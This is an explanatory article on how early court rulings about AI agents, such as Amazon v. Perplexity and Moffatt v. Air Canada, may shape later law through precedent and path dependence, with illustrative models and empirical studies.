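# Early court rulings on autonomous AI agents and path dependence in the law

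## AI agents, courts and precedent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with tools, acting for a user or a company. Since 2024, courts and tribunals have begun to decide who is responsible for what these systems do: who enters a website when an AI agent logs in, whether a company must keep a promise its software made, and who pays when the software causes harm. There are few rulings so far, and most come from the United States. In August 2026, a federal appeal court found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF. Lawyers study the first rulings closely because courts in the United States, and in other countries whose law grew out of England's, build on earlier decisions. Path dependence means that earlier events change which later outcomes are likely. Here, the first rulings may shape later law because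 they came first, whether or not they suit later, more capable systems.

### AI agents and legal agents

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, using tools to reach a goal. The law firm Baker McKenzie adopts that description in a June 2026 guide for companies and gives two examples, a system that answers customer complaints and issues refunds on its own, and one that schedules job interviews and evaluates the candidates. Disputes about chatbots mostly concern the text they produce. An AI agent can also spend money or change a record in someone else's computer, so older bodies of law that govern conduct become relevant.

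Shopping is an everyday use of AI agents. eCommerceNews' *AI shopping agents reshape retail buying & checkout* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 retailers and technology companies were rolling out assistants that search catalogues, compare options, fill the basket and complete the purchase. A customer who has already logged in to Amazon in her browser might tell its built-in assistant to buy a pair of running shoes for under $100, and the software would choose the steps. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant of this kind. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the customer's own computer exchanges data with Amazon.

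The assistant might misread the shopper's preferences and buy a more expensive pair of shoes than she wanted. She may call the charge unauthorised while her bank considers it valid, which the payments news site PYMNTS gives as an example of how disputes could become more complicated. The retailer may never have wanted automated shoppers in its store. The developer, whose servers controlled each click, has no contract with the retailer for the shoes.

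The word "agent" has a much older meaning in law. A legal agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, so that the agent's acts can bind the principal. An employee who orders stock for a shop is a legal agent, and the shop must pay the supplier. The usual American definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that courts often follow. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the principal must show assent to the arrangement, and the agent must consent to it. Software cannot consent in the ordinary sense. *Delegating to Machines*, a slide deck for lawyers, adds that under the Restatement an agent must be a person with legal capacity, and that nobody can sue an AI system. So the word "agent" in a product's name has no legal effect. Whether courts should still apply the rules for legal agents to AI systems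 is an open question.

### Common law, statute and precedent

Legislatures enact statutes, while judges develop common law as they decide disputes. Bray (2025), in *The Concept of the Common Law*, describes how judges make new law while speaking as if they had found it already there. Because a court announces a principle as what the law always was, the principle applies to conduct from before the ruling, including AI agents already on the market. Statutes usually apply only from a date that the legislature sets.

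A legislature can override a court decision by passing a new law, which judges must then apply, according to a teaching page from LSU Law. But judges still have to interpret statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the United States federal law against unauthorised access to computers, dates from 1986 and punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Its drafters did not have to consider who is accessing the computer when software clicks on a customer's behalf, so a judge has to decide, and that decision then guides the next judge who reads the same words. Courts in civil-law countries, which include China and most of the European Union, rely more on codes. If a judge there goes beyond the text of the code, the ruling may not apply to other parties, according to LexisNexis' *Intro to American Legal System*.

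A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must follow (binding precedent) or may follow if its reasoning convinces them (persuasive precedent). In the common law, a lower court must follow a binding precedent even if it thinks the ruling is wrong. Most cases create no precedent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened.

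Only the holding of a binding decision, the part the court needed to reach its result, binds later courts. They may ignore the rest of the opinion, which lawyers call *obiter dictum*. Judges seldom label the holding, and its breadth can be hard to determine. In the classic illustration, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The holding could be a rule about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure if carelessly made. Later courts will similarly decide whether a ruling on an AI shopping assistant covers only browser assistants that work from screenshots or all software that a user directs.

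When a precedent seems to fit badly, a court has two options. One is to distinguish the precedent, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a fact that matters. For example, a court might hold that the user, not the developer, enters a website when the software runs on the user's computer and follows the user's instruction. A later case could meet both conditions but involve software that worked overnight and chose the website itself. The court may rule that the developer enters the website on those facts. The Encyclopedia gives two limits on distinguishing. The new rule must keep the conditions of the old one and add to them, and it must still produce the same result in the earlier case. The ruling about overnight software meets both requirements.

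Overruling a precedent is more drastic than distinguishing it, because a court with the power to overrule declares the precedent wrong and ends its legal force. A trial judge can never overrule an appeal court but can distinguish its rulings, so courts may narrow a poor early precedent through exceptions for years before any court overrules it.

### A ladder of authority

How much a ruling settles depends on which court issued it and at what stage of the case. Press coverage is an unreliable source for both details.

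Small-claims tribunals are at the bottom of the legal hierarchy. The best-known ruling on an AI system's promises, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, an online body that hears certain claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, according to *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, a note by the law firm Alexander Holburn. The tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong statements about bereavement fares. In an unrelated case, a tribunal member described the tribunal's earlier decisions as "not binding", though persuasive. Insurance Business' *BC tribunal walks back own ruling, refuses Co-Operators benefits jurisdiction* reports that another member has since abandoned her own 2024 ruling on an insurance question because a higher court in the province decided the point differently.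 American law firms, including Frankfurt Kurnit, still cite the chatbot ruling to their clients, though any influence it has comes only from its reasoning.

The next level up is a trial court's order on a motion to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the judge to end the case at the start. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then allow the claim. If so, the case continues. The leading example for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal trial court in California. Workday sells software for screening job applicants, and the judge let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that it acted as a legal agent of the employers who used the software. Because the judge assumed the alleged facts were true, the order does not establish that Workday discriminated. Other judges are also free to reject the theory. A federal trial judge's decision does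 not bind any other judge, or even the same judge in a different case, a rule the U.S. Supreme Court quoted from a standard treatise in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011).

A preliminary injunction also comes from a trial court. It forbids some conduct until the case is over, based on the judge's estimate of who is likely to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that the parties at that point have usually had neither a full chance to present their case nor a final decision on it. An injunction is therefore no stronger as precedent than any other trial-court order, but it can affect business far more, because a company may have to switch off a product at once. In March 2026 a trial judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. Baker McKenzie's guide in June noted that the order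 was on hold pending appeal, but still relied on it to advise that a user's permission "may not be enough". In August the appeal court threw the order out.

Binding precedent begins with appeal rulings. The federal system has 94 trial districts under 12 regional courts of appeals, which normally sit in panels of three judges. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) explains that a panel's decision binds every federal trial court in the region but no other court of appeals, and that the court that issued it needs a reason beyond disagreement to depart from it. A larger bench of the same court, sitting *en banc*, can replace the decision. Only published decisions are binding in this way, and appeal courts decide many routine cases in unpublished rulings that bind nobody outside the case.

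In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, held in a published ruling that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The judges deliberately kept the holding narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Federal trial judges in those states must now follow the ruling on what "access" means in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the facts match. The panel read a similar California statute the same way, but California courts need not follow that reading, because federal appeals courts do not bind state courts.

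The Supreme Court of the United States binds every court in the country on federal law, but each state's highest court has final authority over that state's law. Most of the law of contract, agency and injury is state law, so a single Supreme Court ruling could settle the meaning of the CFAA without resolving the dispute over the shoes. A supreme court can also overrule its own decisions. Wayne and colleagues list factors that the U.S. Supreme Court weighs when it considers doing so, including the quality of the old reasoning, how workable the rule has proved, what has changed since, and how far people have relied on it. For AI agents, the last two are likely to conflict, because fast-changing technology is a reason to reopen an early rule, while the businesses that have grown up around the rule are a reason to keep it.

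### Four ways to classify an AI agent

A court at any level that must decide who is responsible for an AI agent has to classify the system. The four main classifications each tend to place the loss on a different party.

| The court treats the AI agent as | Reasoning | Who tends to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tool | The person who directs the software is the one who acts | The user |
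| The maker's product | The software is an article that may have a defective design or lack a warning | The developer or seller, if the injured person proves the defect |
| Something like a legal agent | The software acts for a principal, so its acts within the authority given count as the principal's | The user or deployer on whose behalf it acts |
| A legal person | The software has duties of its own | The AI agent in name; in practice the injured person, unless the law gives the agent money or insurance |

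In the shoe example, the legal argument depends on how the law classifies the assistant. If it is a tool, the customer bought an expensive pair and must pay. Under rules like those for legal agents, she can argue that she authorised nothing above $100, and the shop can answer that it reasonably believed she had. If she treats the assistant as a defective product, she pays the shop and seeks compensation from the developer. If the assistant were a legal person, the shop's claim would be against the assistant, which has no money.

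In the Amazon case, Perplexity likened its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The judges called the assistant a "tool", but only "for statutory purposes", and left injury claims open. The same assistant could therefore be the user's tool under the CFAA and the maker's product in a suit over harm. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks in a comment beneath McCarthy's post whether the ruling means Amazon could now bring its claims against users.

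Legal personhood for AI agents is a remote possibility. Air Canada came close to claiming it when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected the argument. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to keep rejecting it because an AI system can't pay damages or appear in court. A California statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the related defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

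### The first answer and the tenth

A single appeal ruling is now enough to set a binding precedent, but Bray explains that common-law courts historically recognised one only after a series of consistent decisions. Under that practice, the first ruling on an AI agent would have been one piece of evidence for a rule that judges would settle later, after many disputes.

The first ruling on a question about AI agents can matter more than later ones, even though later courts ought to know more, having seen more products and more ways for them to fail. A later judge must follow a ruling from the appeal court above or find a difference in the facts, but is free to disagree with a tribunal or a trial judge. Even then, companies may already have written their contracts and built their software around the first ruling. Bray thinks common-law courts can abandon any line of precedent given enough time,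 but struggle to make large changes because their search for the right rule has to start from the existing ones.

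## How an early ruling shapes the rulings that follow

Scholars disagree about how strongly an early ruling affects later cases. Some, drawing on economics and biology, expect early rulings to persist whether or not they are good. Others expect later lawsuits to gradually eliminate the bad ones. The results of the largest test so far, on several hundred American construction disputes, fit neither view well.

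### Three kinds of path dependence

Most legal writing on the subject starts from *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), by the law professor Oona Hathaway. She argues that the doctrine of precedent makes case law path dependent by design, and describes three types of path dependence: increasing returns, evolutionary and sequencing.

Under increasing returns, each decision makes the next one more likely to go the same way. *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (Sourgens 2016) summarises the argument that following an earlier decision takes a judge less effort than solving the problem from scratch and gives more precise results. A test also takes less effort to follow as more courts apply it. After ten courts have applied it, the eleventh can look up how it works on most facts, and the lawyers on both sides have probably argued their case in its terms.

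New York law on careless audits may be an example of an early ruling shaping later ones. In 1931 the state's highest court, in an opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, held that an accountant owes no duty to lenders who lose money by relying on a negligent audit. Most other states have since abandoned that position, but New York courts still block such suits. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) suggests that Cardozo's lasting prestige may also explain why New York is unusually strict about negligence claims for purely financial loss.

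Judges who rely on precedent to save effort can miss a change in the facts. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, precedent reduces the need for judges to justify a decision as long as they see nothing new in the case, which arguably discourages them from looking for differences. For example, a judge who has an existing test for browser assistants may apply it without asking whether the software in the case is still a browser assistant.

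Evolutionary path dependence concerns the pace of legal change. In the passages that Sourgens quotes, Hathaway describes long stable periods that end in short bursts of rapid change. Between these bursts, judges adjust old rules only slightly, and if society changes faster than the rules do, the law is permanently behind.

The law of workplace accidents followed this pattern. Under three common-law defences, injured workers in nineteenth-century America could lose a suit against their employer because a fellow employee had caused the accident, because they had accepted the job's dangers by taking it, or because they had also been careless. Reformers attacked these rules in the first decade of the twentieth century, and in 1910 New York's legislature enacted a scheme that compensated workers without regard to fault. By the end of the decade, 39 more state legislatures had followed, according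 to Witt, in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*. Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, also treats politics as a source of sudden legal change, and adds that what survives between such changes depends partly on chance features of the starting point.

Sequencing path dependence arises because courts take up questions one at a time. The order of the questions can determine the outcome even if no judge changes her mind. For example, suppose a panel of three judges must classify an AI agent, and the judges rank the options as follows.

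| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | User's tool | Maker's product | Legal agent |
| B | Maker's product | Legal agent | User's tool |
| C | Legal agent | User's tool | Maker's product |

In each case the parties argue for two of the three classifications, and the judges treat the losing one as permanently rejected. If the first case is between "tool" and "product", judges A and C choose "tool". In a second case between "tool" and "legal agent", judges B and C choose "legal agent", which becomes the law. If the first case is instead between "product" and "legal agent", "product" wins but then loses to "tool". If the first case is between "tool" and "legal agent", "legal agent" wins but then loses to "product". Any of the three can therefore become the law, depending only on which dispute comes first.

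Stearns argues that litigants with a cause can exploit the influence of early rulings on later ones by bringing cases to the U.S. Supreme Court in a favourable order, even when the justices stay the same (*Grains of Sand or Butterfly Effect*, 2013). He thinks the rules on who may sue make this strategy harder. Jonathan Siegel, one of his critics, considers those rules about as effective as a few grains of sand in a machine.

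Hathaway concludes that, other things being equal, courts should consider following precedent less strictly where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. Sourgens defends the constraint of precedent because owners and businesses can plan around a rule they expect to last, and because slow change gives judges time to fit new circumstances into existing law. He accepts that the law will be inefficient in the meantime. This is a larger concession for AI agents than for most subjects, since the software would go through many generations during a ten-year lag.

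### When persistence does harm

A rule that lasts because it came first may still be a good rule. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence by what people knew and what they could have done about it. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm because it is as good as any other, as when a man parts his hair on the left for life because he once happened to. In second-degree path dependence, people later regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. Third-degree path dependence is a remediable error, in which a better arrangement is or was available, people could have known about it, and its benefits exceed the cost of switching, but they do not adopt it.

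The test counts the cost of switching, so if a change would cost more than it gained, keeping the old rule is the better choice, however unfortunate its history. Roe's categories are similar, but his strongest one covers a highly inefficient rule that people cannot correct.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets produce many remediable errors, because anyone who finds a way to fix one can profit from it. They are less confident about law. In their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998), they write that the role of precedent makes path dependence in law seem almost self-evident, so the burden of proof has fallen on those who think the law tends toward efficiency.

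The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling, which treats the user as the one who accesses a website, illustrates how the categories would apply. Suppose this reading works well for an assistant that follows instructions in a browser but badly for software that runs unattended for weeks. If the judges could not have foreseen that software, the persistence of their reading would be a second-degree case. It would become a remediable error if later courts saw the poor fit and kept the reading even though correcting it would do less harm than keeping it.

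Case-by-case lawmaking can also narrow later choices without anyone intending it. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* finds this risk at the Federal Trade Commission, the United States consumer-protection agency, which has developed much of its privacy policy through individual enforcement cases. One of the agency's newer remedies, algorithmic disgorgement, makes a company delete algorithms it built with improperly obtained data. The essay argues that even this new remedy can carry on the agency's old theory of what counts as harm.

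### A numerical illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the first ruling can matter much more than the hundredth. Suppose two rulings exist, one that treats an AI agent as the user's tool and one that treats it as the maker's product. Each new court ignores the merits and picks "tool" with a probability equal to the share of "tool" rulings so far.

At the start that probability is 1/2. If the first new court picks "tool", the count is two to one, and the next court picks "tool" with probability 2/3. The expected long-run share of "tool" rulings also rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because the expected share in this process never drifts. With *t* "tool" rulings out of *n*, the next court adds on average *t*/*n* of a "tool" ruling, so the expected share afterwards is

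(*t* + *t*/*n*) / (*n* + 1) = *t*/*n*,

the same as before. A single ruling therefore moved the long-run expectation by almost 17 percentage points. Once there are 100 rulings, split evenly, one more "tool" ruling moves it from 50 percent to 51/101, or about half a percentage point.

These are averages, and individual histories vary widely. Even after a first new ruling for "tool", there is a one-in-four chance that most rulings in the long run will be for "product".

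Judges may favour the majority view more than proportionally, for example because they do not want to be the only dissenters. Suppose the probabilities are proportional to the squares of the counts. If the earlier rulings favour "tool" two to one, the next court picks "tool" with probability 4/5. In this version, every court from some point on picks the same classification. The table compares the two versions.

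| Rulings so far | Expected long-run share of "tool" after one more "tool" ruling, courts choosing in proportion | The same, courts choosing by the squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 "tool", 1 "product" | 67% | 88% |
| 50 "tool", 50 "product" | 50.5% | 57% |

Under the rule that uses squares, each percentage is also the chance that "tool" becomes the only classification in use. An evenly divided body of law is unstable, and even the 101st ruling has a noticeable effect.

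If some courts in the proportional version decide afresh instead of following precedent, their view of the merits determines the expected share in the long run, but this can take a very long time. The expected share is different in a history where the first new ruling was "tool" than in one where it was "product". That gap takes about 3,500 more rulings to halve if one court in ten decides afresh, but only ten if half of them do.

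A supreme court can overrule a whole line of cases at once. If there are 60 "tool" rulings and 40 "product" rulings, and it overrules the 60, only "product" rulings are left. Every later court that chooses in proportion to the rulings still standing then picks "product". The overruling decision has then replaced the first ruling as a strong influence on later courts.

Real judges read the reasoning of earlier decisions as well as counting them, and court hierarchy matters more than in the illustration. The illustration is a poor fit for trial judges bound by an appeal ruling, and is closer to how the regional appeal courts, or the highest courts of the 50 states, influence one another.

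### Why a bad rule might not last

The illustration leaves out the people who lose under a bad rule and keep going back to court. In separate 1977 articles, Paul Rubin and George Priest argued that these litigants improve the law over time. An inefficient rule causes larger losses than an efficient one, so the parties have more reason to litigate rather than settle. Courts therefore get more chances to replace bad rules than good ones, even if judges are not trying to make the law efficient.

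Another hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a bad rule has a 10 percent chance of being challenged in any year, a good rule has a 2 percent chance, and judges decide every challenge by tossing a coin. Each year, the bad rule then has a 5 percent chance of being replaced by the good one, and the good rule has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by the bad one. Over a long period, the good rule is in force five-sixths of the time.

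The argument depends on people challenging less efficient precedents more often, and Gillian Hadfield objected in 1992 that they don't necessarily do so. For example, a bad rule on AI shopping assistants might cost thousands of customers a few dollars each, too little for any of them to sue. Zywicki argues in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* that judge-made law used to be more efficient than it is now. He attributes the decline to changes in legal institutions, since courts used to compete with each other and precedent was less binding.

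Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, use a different argument to reach a more cautiously optimistic conclusion. They assume that each judge is biased toward one kind of party, and that these biases differ between judges. They also assume that changing the law takes effort and invites criticism, so only judges who strongly dislike the existing rule will do it. Finally, they assume that judges change the law mainly by distinguishing precedents, not by overruling them.

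Their example is a man bitten by an unleashed dog. The danger depends on how aggressive the dog is, *a*, and how crowded the place is, *d*, each measured from 0 to 1. The owner should pay if *a* + *d* is at least 1. So the owner of even the gentlest golden retriever should pay for a bite on a packed playground, and the owner of a pit bull should not pay for one in an empty forest.

The first case concerns only the dog's aggressiveness, and a judge can rule only on the facts before the court. She might hold that owners pay if their dog's aggressiveness score is above 1/2. If too much caution harms society as much as too little, that is the best cut-off she can choose, but it still gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all cases. In a later case, how crowded the location is also matters. A second judge can keep the cut-off and add that owners of dogs above it pay where crowding is at least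 1/4, while owners of other dogs pay where it is at least 3/4. This reduces the wrong answers to one case in eight.

A biased judge can use the same technique to undo a precedent. If the first ruling made every owner pay, a later judge can limit it to the most crowded places, which in practice ends liability. Gennaioli and Shleifer nevertheless find that legal change improves the law on average, even when judges are extremely biased, because opposite biases tend to cancel out and each new distinction brings in a relevant fact. They call this result the Cardozo Theorem, after Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the eccentricities of judges balance one another. But they describe the conditions for fully efficient law as "implausibly strict". When they also allowed judges in their model to overrule precedents, the law became more volatile and did not settle on efficient rules.

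An early ruling on AI agents might similarly depend on one fact, such as whose computer runs the browser, and a later court could add another, such as how much the software decides for itself. But in the model, the right answer stays the same while the judges learn about it, since the dogs do not become more dangerous from one case to the next.

Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez (2008) find in *Case Law versus Statute Law* that if the best rule is constant, case law does better than statute in the long run, because a series of rulings makes the law more efficient and predictable, while a statute does not improve by itself. This holds even if the legislature represents the public better than individual judges do. They also find that if the best rule changes over time, the law does best with both case law and legislation. The best rule for AI agents clearly does change, so the case for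 leaving them entirely to judges is weaker than the Cardozo Theorem alone would imply.

### A test on 461 decisions

Niblett and colleagues tested the optimistic theories on the economic loss rule, which bars tort suits for purely financial loss. Tort is the law of civil wrongs outside contract. If a builder carelessly installs windows and they let in the rain, the owner has to rely on the contract to recover the cost of refitting them, but can sue in tort if the rain also ruins the furniture.

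In 1965, two state courts disagreed about whether the buyer of a defective product could sue in tort for financial losses. California's highest court held that the buyer of a truck with bad brakes could recover his repair costs and lost profits only under the seller's warranty. A New Jersey court let the buyer of a defective carpet sue the manufacturer in tort after the dealer had gone out of business. Most American courts later followed California.

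Construction is a good industry for testing whether courts converge on the same rule, because it works in much the same way across the United States and its technology changed little between 1970 and 2005, the period studied. If judges were gradually finding the best rule, nothing about the industry should have stopped them.

The researchers searched a legal database for state appeal decisions in construction disputes that raised the rule. They split cases that contained several disputes and removed those that did not fit, which left 461 decisions. They read each opinion and recorded whether the court had applied the rule or made an exception. They classed an exception as generally recognised if the vast majority of states accept it, as they do for fraud, and as idiosyncratic if only some courts accepted it and another court had applied the rule on similar facts. They recorded the legal rule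 in each opinion and not just who won, because the mix of disputes that parties choose to appeal can distort win rates.

| What the court did | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | 290 | 63% |
| Made a generally recognised exception | 114 | 25% |
| Made an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

Exceptions became less common from the 1970s until the early 1990s, then became more common again. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about a tenth of decisions by the mid-1990s and then rose too. Courts were adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected, so new legal arguments do not explain that rise. Niblett and colleagues acknowledge that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have reported that the law had converged. With the later decisions included, they found no stable convergence.

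The states also differed greatly. New York courts made exceptions in 16 percent of their decisions and California courts in 53 percent. Courts in Colorado held that builders owe homeowners a duty in tort, while courts in neighbouring Utah held that they do not. The researchers checked whether economic growth, the way a state selects its judges, or the judges' ideology explained the differences, and none did.

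This is fairly strong evidence against convergence on good rules, because opposite rules are unlikely to each be the best one for the same industry. At least one judge also dissented in 19 percent of the decisions that made idiosyncratic exceptions, compared with 9 percent of those that made generally recognised ones. A defender of the common law could still reply that the facts differed in ways the coding did not capture, and Niblett and colleagues concede that their method cannot rule this out.

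The study also offers some evidence against lock-in, at least at the national level. A rule that had gained ground for 20 years lost some of it without any change in the industry, which is hard to explain if the rule was locked in. The U.S. Supreme Court's endorsement did not secure the rule's position either. In 1986 the Court adopted the strict version in a shipping case, which state courts did not have to follow. The researchers found no effect on the speed of convergence, and the share of state decisions citing the case fell after the early 1990s.

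The evidence within individual states is mixed. Neighbouring states had lasting differences, as one would expect if each were on its own path. But exceptions became less common in California and more common in Florida, and in states with more than ten decisions, the first ten were more likely than later ones to contain idiosyncratic exceptions, so some early answers did not last. Niblett and colleagues did not examine whether a state's first ruling predicted its later ones, which would be the most direct test of path dependence. Their data are also weaker for the early years because their search missed the many opinions from the 1970s and 1980s that never mention the rule by name.

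### How firmly precedent holds at the top

The strength of precedent matters most in courts that can overrule themselves. *The Limited Path Dependency of Precedent* (Gerhardt, 2005) argues that precedent constrains courts less than theories of path dependence imply. Gerhardt's later book, *The Power of Precedent*, shows that the U.S. Supreme Court very rarely overrules a precedent and that individual justices seldom call for it. According to *Adrian Vermeule Reviews Michael J. Gerhardt's "The Power of Precedent"*, Gerhardt's explanation is that justices respect the precedents of others because they want the same respect for their own. Gerhardt also identifies a few "super-precedents" with unusually strong influence, such as *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which is usually credited with establishing that judges may strike down unconstitutional laws.

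Courts may rarely overrule old decisions even if precedent constrains them only weakly, because old decisions can survive for other reasons. The Supreme Court chooses which questions it hears, and as *Agenda Control and Precedent* points out, it reconsiders a precedent only if the justices first put it on the agenda. A decision can therefore stand for decades without any justice having endorsed it. According to *Precedent as Permission*, judges may also follow old decisions when nothing obliges them to, because precedent gives them a fairly good answer quickly and some protection against political pressure.

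### Signs of lock-in

A rule's age is therefore poor evidence of lock-in. A better test is whether judges would choose the rule again if they could easily abandon it. The table lists signs that an observer could check in published opinions and statutes.

| Where to look | Sign of lock-in | Sign of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who must follow the rule | They apply it but write that another rule would be better | They defend it with reasons of their own |
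| Courts that are free to reject it | They weigh the alternatives and choose a different rule | They weigh the alternatives and adopt it |
| Exceptions | Judges keep adding them, and other courts reject them | There are few, and most courts accept the same ones |
| Changed circumstances | Judges apply the rule after the original reasons for it have gone | The reasons still hold, or judges revise the rule |
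| After a statute or higher court removes the constraint | Judges or lawmakers quickly abandon the rule | They keep it |

No single sign of lock-in is conclusive. For instance, Niblett and colleagues found many disputed exceptions to a rule that was not firmly locked in. The most direct evidence is probably complaints from judges who criticise a rule but still follow it, because these distinguish the judge's own view from what precedent requires. The rapid spread of workers' compensation after 1910 is also evidence, since so many states probably wouldn't have replaced the old defences within ten years if those defences had been broadly accepted. But this kind of evidence appears only after the lock-in has ended.

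An observer also needs to know how hard the rule would be to change. Bell's *Path Dependence and Legal Development* argues that this depends on how embedded a legal approach is, meaning how many other parts of the law rely on it. Railways have a similar problem. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* explains that the standard track width has outlasted all the early nineteenth-century equipment built for it. Railways almost never replace everything at once, so new track and wheels have to fit whatever is still in service. If insurance policies, software contracts and other legal rules all come to assume that the user is the one who accesses a website, a court could not easily change that definition in isolation.

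Citation counts are limited evidence of a ruling's influence or the quality of its reasoning. After the Supreme Court's 1986 shipping decision, state courts in construction cases denied recovery in 76 percent of the decisions that cited it and in 63 percent of those that did not. The decision may have influenced the courts that cited it, but Niblett and colleagues warn that courts may have cited it to justify a result they already preferred. The same caution applies to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Amazon and Perplexity, which trial judges in the nine western states will cite because they have to. If a court elsewhere considered the alternatives and then adopted the same reading, that would be much better evidence that the reading is a good one.

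## Which disputes become precedents, and how business adapts to them

Courts can rule only on disputes that somebody brings to them and pursues to judgment. Most disputes over AI agents will probably end earlier, many of them in private, and the companies involved have some control over which ones reach judgment. Published opinions are therefore a poor sample of what goes wrong with AI agents.

### From a bad purchase to a published opinion

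Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant for running shoes under $100 and it spends $160. Before she can claim anything, she has to work out whether the fault lies with the browser's developer, the supplier of the underlying AI model, the retailer, or herself, if her instruction was unclear. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* describes disputes in which nobody can clearly explain what the software agreed to or on whose authority. Without a log of each step, she may not be able to name a defendant.

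With $60 at stake, she will probably dispute the charge with her bank instead of hiring a lawyer. In this process, called a chargeback, the merchant loses the money unless it can prove that the customer authorised the payment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The bank applies the card network's rules, and no judge writes an opinion. *Agentic Commerce Series* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons, argues that the network rules may already be the most important rules for purchases by AI agents.

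If she does sue, the company may rely on an arbitration clause, a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator. Arbitration is usually confidential and creates no precedent. Such clauses often also bar class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, and few people would sue alone over $60. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* describes a May 2026 suit accusing OpenAI of letting third parties collect what users typed into ChatGPT. The plaintiff estimates that millions of people were affected, and claims can reach $5,000 per violation. According to the firm, if OpenAI's terms are enforceable, the case becomes one person's confidential arbitration.

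A case that stays in court can still end without a ruling about AI. The plaintiff may settle, as families suing the chatbot company Character.AI did. In May 2026, the plaintiff's side dropped a privacy suit against Perplexity, Meta and Google before any ruling on the merits. A judge may also dismiss a claim on grounds unrelated to the technology. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration but persuaded the judge to dismiss their antitrust claim.

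Only an appeal can produce a binding precedent, and some questions can be appealed sooner than others. Litigants in federal court normally have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal. Preliminary injunctions are an exception, which is why Amazon's suit against Perplexity produced a published appeal ruling only five months after the trial judge's order. A company can also appeal immediately if a judge refuses to order arbitration, but a customer who is ordered into arbitration usually can't appeal until it is over. Early appeals about arbitration clauses therefore come mostly from companies.

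### Who chooses the cases

Galanter (1974), in *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead*, argued that this filtering favours frequent litigants. He distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and prosecutors, from "one-shotters", such as accident victims and divorcing spouses. A repeat player expects many similar cases, so a favourable rule may be worth more to it than winning any one of them. It will settle the cases likely to produce a bad rule and fight or appeal the promising ones. A one-shotter cares about the money or the verdict in her own case, so she has little reason to refuse a good offer for the sake of future litigants.

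Galanter took an example from a study of car manufacturers and their dealers. A federal statute let dealers sue manufacturers for acting in bad faith, but did not specify what good faith required. Manufacturers could justify spending $40,000 on lawyers for a case they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted a ruling to guide later dealings. They could settle cases where the facts favoured the dealer and litigate their stronger ones, which led to a series of rulings in their favour.

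The effect can be large even if every judge is impartial. Suppose users bring 100 suits against a developer, and each side deserves to win 50. The developer settles 40 of the suits it would lose and 10 of those it would win. If judges decide the other 50 correctly, the developer wins 40 of them, or 80 percent, although the original disputes were evenly split. A later judge who counted the precedents on each side would be misled.

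Galanter presented his argument as speculative and listed several limits. A company cannot fight every case, and most lawsuits do not depend on a disputed rule. Its employees may also have their own priorities. An insurance manager, for example, may go to trial because approving a large settlement could damage his career. Galanter's figures on the United States government give his argument mixed support. The government appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could take to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. It won about 70 percent of its appeals, but appellants as a group won about two-thirds, so its selectiveness made little visible difference. By 1999, at least one critic thought nobody had shown that repeat playing mattered much in litigation.

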